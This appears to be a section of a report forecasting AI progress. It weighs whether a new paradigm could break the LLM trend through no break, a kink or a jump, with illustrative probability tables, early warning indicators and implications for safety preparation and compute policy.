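Alexander thinks that after the discovery, developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms while more compute still makes LLMs better. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had before progress resumed where LLMs left off.

Developers have tried alternatives while LLMs were still improving. OpenAI trained o1, Moonshot put its new attention layers into a flagship model, and Meta paid for LeCun's research for years. But the first two fitted easily into existing models, and Meta did not base its main products on LeCun's approach. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed to Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as another exception, but agreed that most researchers won't look for alternatives until scaling stalls.

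Another reader suggested that a large company might not bother with continual learning because it already trains a new model every couple of months, and a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade. Alexander's claim is therefore too strong for modest changes but plausible for radical ones. If the claim is right, it also weakens the case for a smooth transition, because spare compute would accumulate in the meantime.

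Another of Alexander's arguments suggests that developers could use that compute quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. With today's data centres, they could quickly give a method discovered in 2030 enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. This is a good reason to expect little delay after the discovery. But a method that gets in a few months the compute that the transformer got in five years could easily improve faster than LLMs did.

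The two-curve model shows the same problem. In it, progress continues at the old rate only if LLMs have slowed down and the new paradigm improves about as fast as they used to. But Epoch found that reasoning models, the latest landmark on Alexander's list, improved two to three times as fast as their predecessors. His forecast is possible, but there is no strong reason to make it the default.

### A forecast with branches

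A forecaster can treat the old trend continuing as one possibility and assign probabilities to others. To do this, the forecaster has to estimate how likely a new paradigm is to take the lead within some period and, if one does, how likely it is to break the trend.

The following numbers are illustrative. On the index used earlier in this report, AI stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year. Suppose a new paradigm has a 35 per cent chance of taking the lead within five years, which is close to the rule's figure for the transformer. If it does, the chances are 40 per cent for no break, 40 per cent for a kink and 20 per cent for a jump. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the change always comes after two years. A kink raises the yearly gain to 30 points. A jump does the same and also adds 100 points at once.

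| Branch | Calculation | Chance | Score in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new paradigm | 100% − 35% | 65% | 150 |
| New paradigm, no break | 35% × 40% | 14% | 150 |
| New paradigm, kink | 35% × 40% | 14% | 210 |
| New paradigm, jump | 35% × 20% | 7% | 310 |

The old trend is right in 79 per cent of cases, so it is the best single guess. The average over all the branches is about 170, a score that none of them produces. Publishing only the average would hide both the likely outcome and the one that most needs preparation.

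If we use the rule's figures for the transformer and keep the same split between branches, the chance of a break is about 6 per cent over one year, 21 per cent over five years and 32 per cent over ten.

The split is harder to estimate than the timing. The transformer and reasoning models suggest that a change within deep learning brings a jump of a year or two at most, sometimes with a lasting kink. They are much weaker evidence about a method that shares little with LLMs, so it makes sense to estimate the two kinds separately. Suppose the 35 per cent consists of 25 per cent for a method close to LLMs and 10 per cent for a very different one. If the chance of a large jump is 5 per cent with the close method and 60 per cent with the different one, the total chance of a large jump is 1.25 + 6, or about 7 per cent, as before. More than four fifths of that risk comes from the less likely kind.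 Byrnes and Greenblatt could still disagree about the 60 per cent even if they agreed on every other number.

Progress may not be smooth even without a new paradigm. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that once AI automates AI research, software will improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. LLMs alone could cause that acceleration. An acceleration in the overall trend therefore doesn't prove that a new paradigm has arrived, so forecasters need to look at the methods AI systems use as well as their scores.

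### Signs that could separate the branches early

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes several tests for a change of regime, including whether simple scaling models still predict performance and whether compute, energy and data still limit progress. Both are worth checking, but a new method in a small laboratory would not affect the scaling laws of LLMs, which could keep holding until the new method overtook LLMs. Earlier warning has to come from measuring the new method directly.

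| What to measure | More consistent with no break | More consistent with a kink | More consistent with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage over LLMs as compute grows | Stays about the same | Grows steadily | Grows steadily, with large clusters still untried |
| Gains from hybrids | Small and steady | Larger with each version | None until the new method works alone |
| Time from first demonstration to frontier use | Several years | A year or two | Weeks or months |
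| Compute used in the best test so far | Close to the largest available | Somewhat below it | A tiny fraction of it |

The advantage from compute is the easiest of these to extrapolate. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as an LLM at 10^18 FLOP, four times at 10^20 and eight times at 10^22. If the pattern holds, it will be 32 times as efficient at 10^26. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, nearly twelvefold a year, a 32-fold gain equals about 17 months of progress. The gain appears gradually if developers go through the intermediate sizes, but most of it appears at once if they go straight from 10^22 to 10^26.

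A good result on this test should make forecasters think a break is more likely. Suppose they would see a growing advantage in 20 per cent of the cases that lead to no break and 60 per cent of those that lead to a kink or a jump. If they started with chances of 40 per cent for no break, 40 for a kink and 20 for a jump, seeing that advantage would change them to about 18, 55 and 27. The chance of a break would rise from 60 to about 82 per cent, but a kink would still be twice as likely as a jump. To tell those two apart, a forecaster also has to know how much unused compute is available and how quickly developers could adapt the method to it.

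Hybrids provide another kind of evidence. If each version of a new component improves an LLM by more than the last, the trend is likely to bend before the crossover. A lack of gains is harder to interpret, because neither a failed idea nor the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects would improve the LLM.

The time between a method's first demonstration and its use in frontier models has varied. It took more than two years to go from chain-of-thought prompting to o1, but under a year for Moonshot's attention layers to go from a moderate-sized test to K3. This interval is also a late sign, since nobody can know its full length until it is over. Forecasters can still note when a method passes from one group to another, or when a developer first uses it in a large training run.

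For some abilities, it may be better to measure progress before the product is useful. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed an AI that could learn on the job but needed a hundred times as much repetition as a person. One expected a crisis well before such systems matched people. Another replied that nobody would use an AI that needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations where a person needs five to ten. Both could be right at different times. If a laboratory recorded the number of demonstrations needed falling from 1,000 to 300 and then to 100, it could extrapolate the trend even with no customers and no effect on standard benchmarks.

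Forecasters can also lose the measures they rely on. Kokotajlo worried in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that by 2027 METR would have basically given up measuring time horizons, because longer tasks cost much more to build and test on people. Forecasters would then struggle to tell whether horizons were still growing steadily or had begun to grow much faster.

### Preparing for each branch

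If the old trend continues without a break, people can use it to plan and correct their plans as new models arrive. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that sets out OpenAI's reasoning without fully endorsing it, explains that researchers could then use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and that governments, which often regulate in response to events, would have events to respond to.

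However, safety methods might not carry over to a new paradigm even if scores rose smoothly. The essay quotes an argument that LLMs are easier to make safe because they begin with detailed knowledge of human values, which an agent trained from scratch in games would lack. A new paradigm could continue the trend in ability exactly and still lose this advantage. Even without that problem, a smooth takeoff can be too fast for ordinary institutions. If a safety technique took two years to develop and one year to adopt, Davidson's median takeoff would be over by the time it was in use.

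A kink mainly upsets plans that depend on dates. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a score of 200 on the illustrative index. The old trend reaches 200 in year ten, so a law that takes effect in year eight seems to come two years early. With the kink, AI reaches 200 before the end of year five, and the law is more than three years late. A law that takes effect when AI reaches 180 would come before the danger in both cases, if someone keeps measuring and the government has prepared the law beforehand.

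With the jump, the score goes from 120 to 220 at once, so even that trigger comes too late. Safety work would have to be finished before the new system existed. Byrnes, whose timetable is two years at most, likewise concludes that people should work on the safety of brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant. One objection is that they may prepare for a design nobody builds, whereas researchers with a working partial version could learn much more in less time. The strength of this objection depends on how likely a useful partial version is to exist for long enough to study.

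Compute policy is difficult for a similar reason. The OpenAI argument is that pausing large training runs lets unused compute accumulate and makes a later jump more likely, so it may be safer to use compute as it becomes available. A commenter on the essay objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies can't simply choose a slow one. A new paradigm complicates this further, because using every available chip for LLMs doesn't remove the compute overhang for their successor.

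Developers could limit that risk by requiring extra tests of any unfamiliar method before moving it from a small experiment to a large cluster, and again at several sizes in between. This would recreate some of the intermediate versions that a sudden change of scale skips. It would not help with a method that reached human level on ten H100s.
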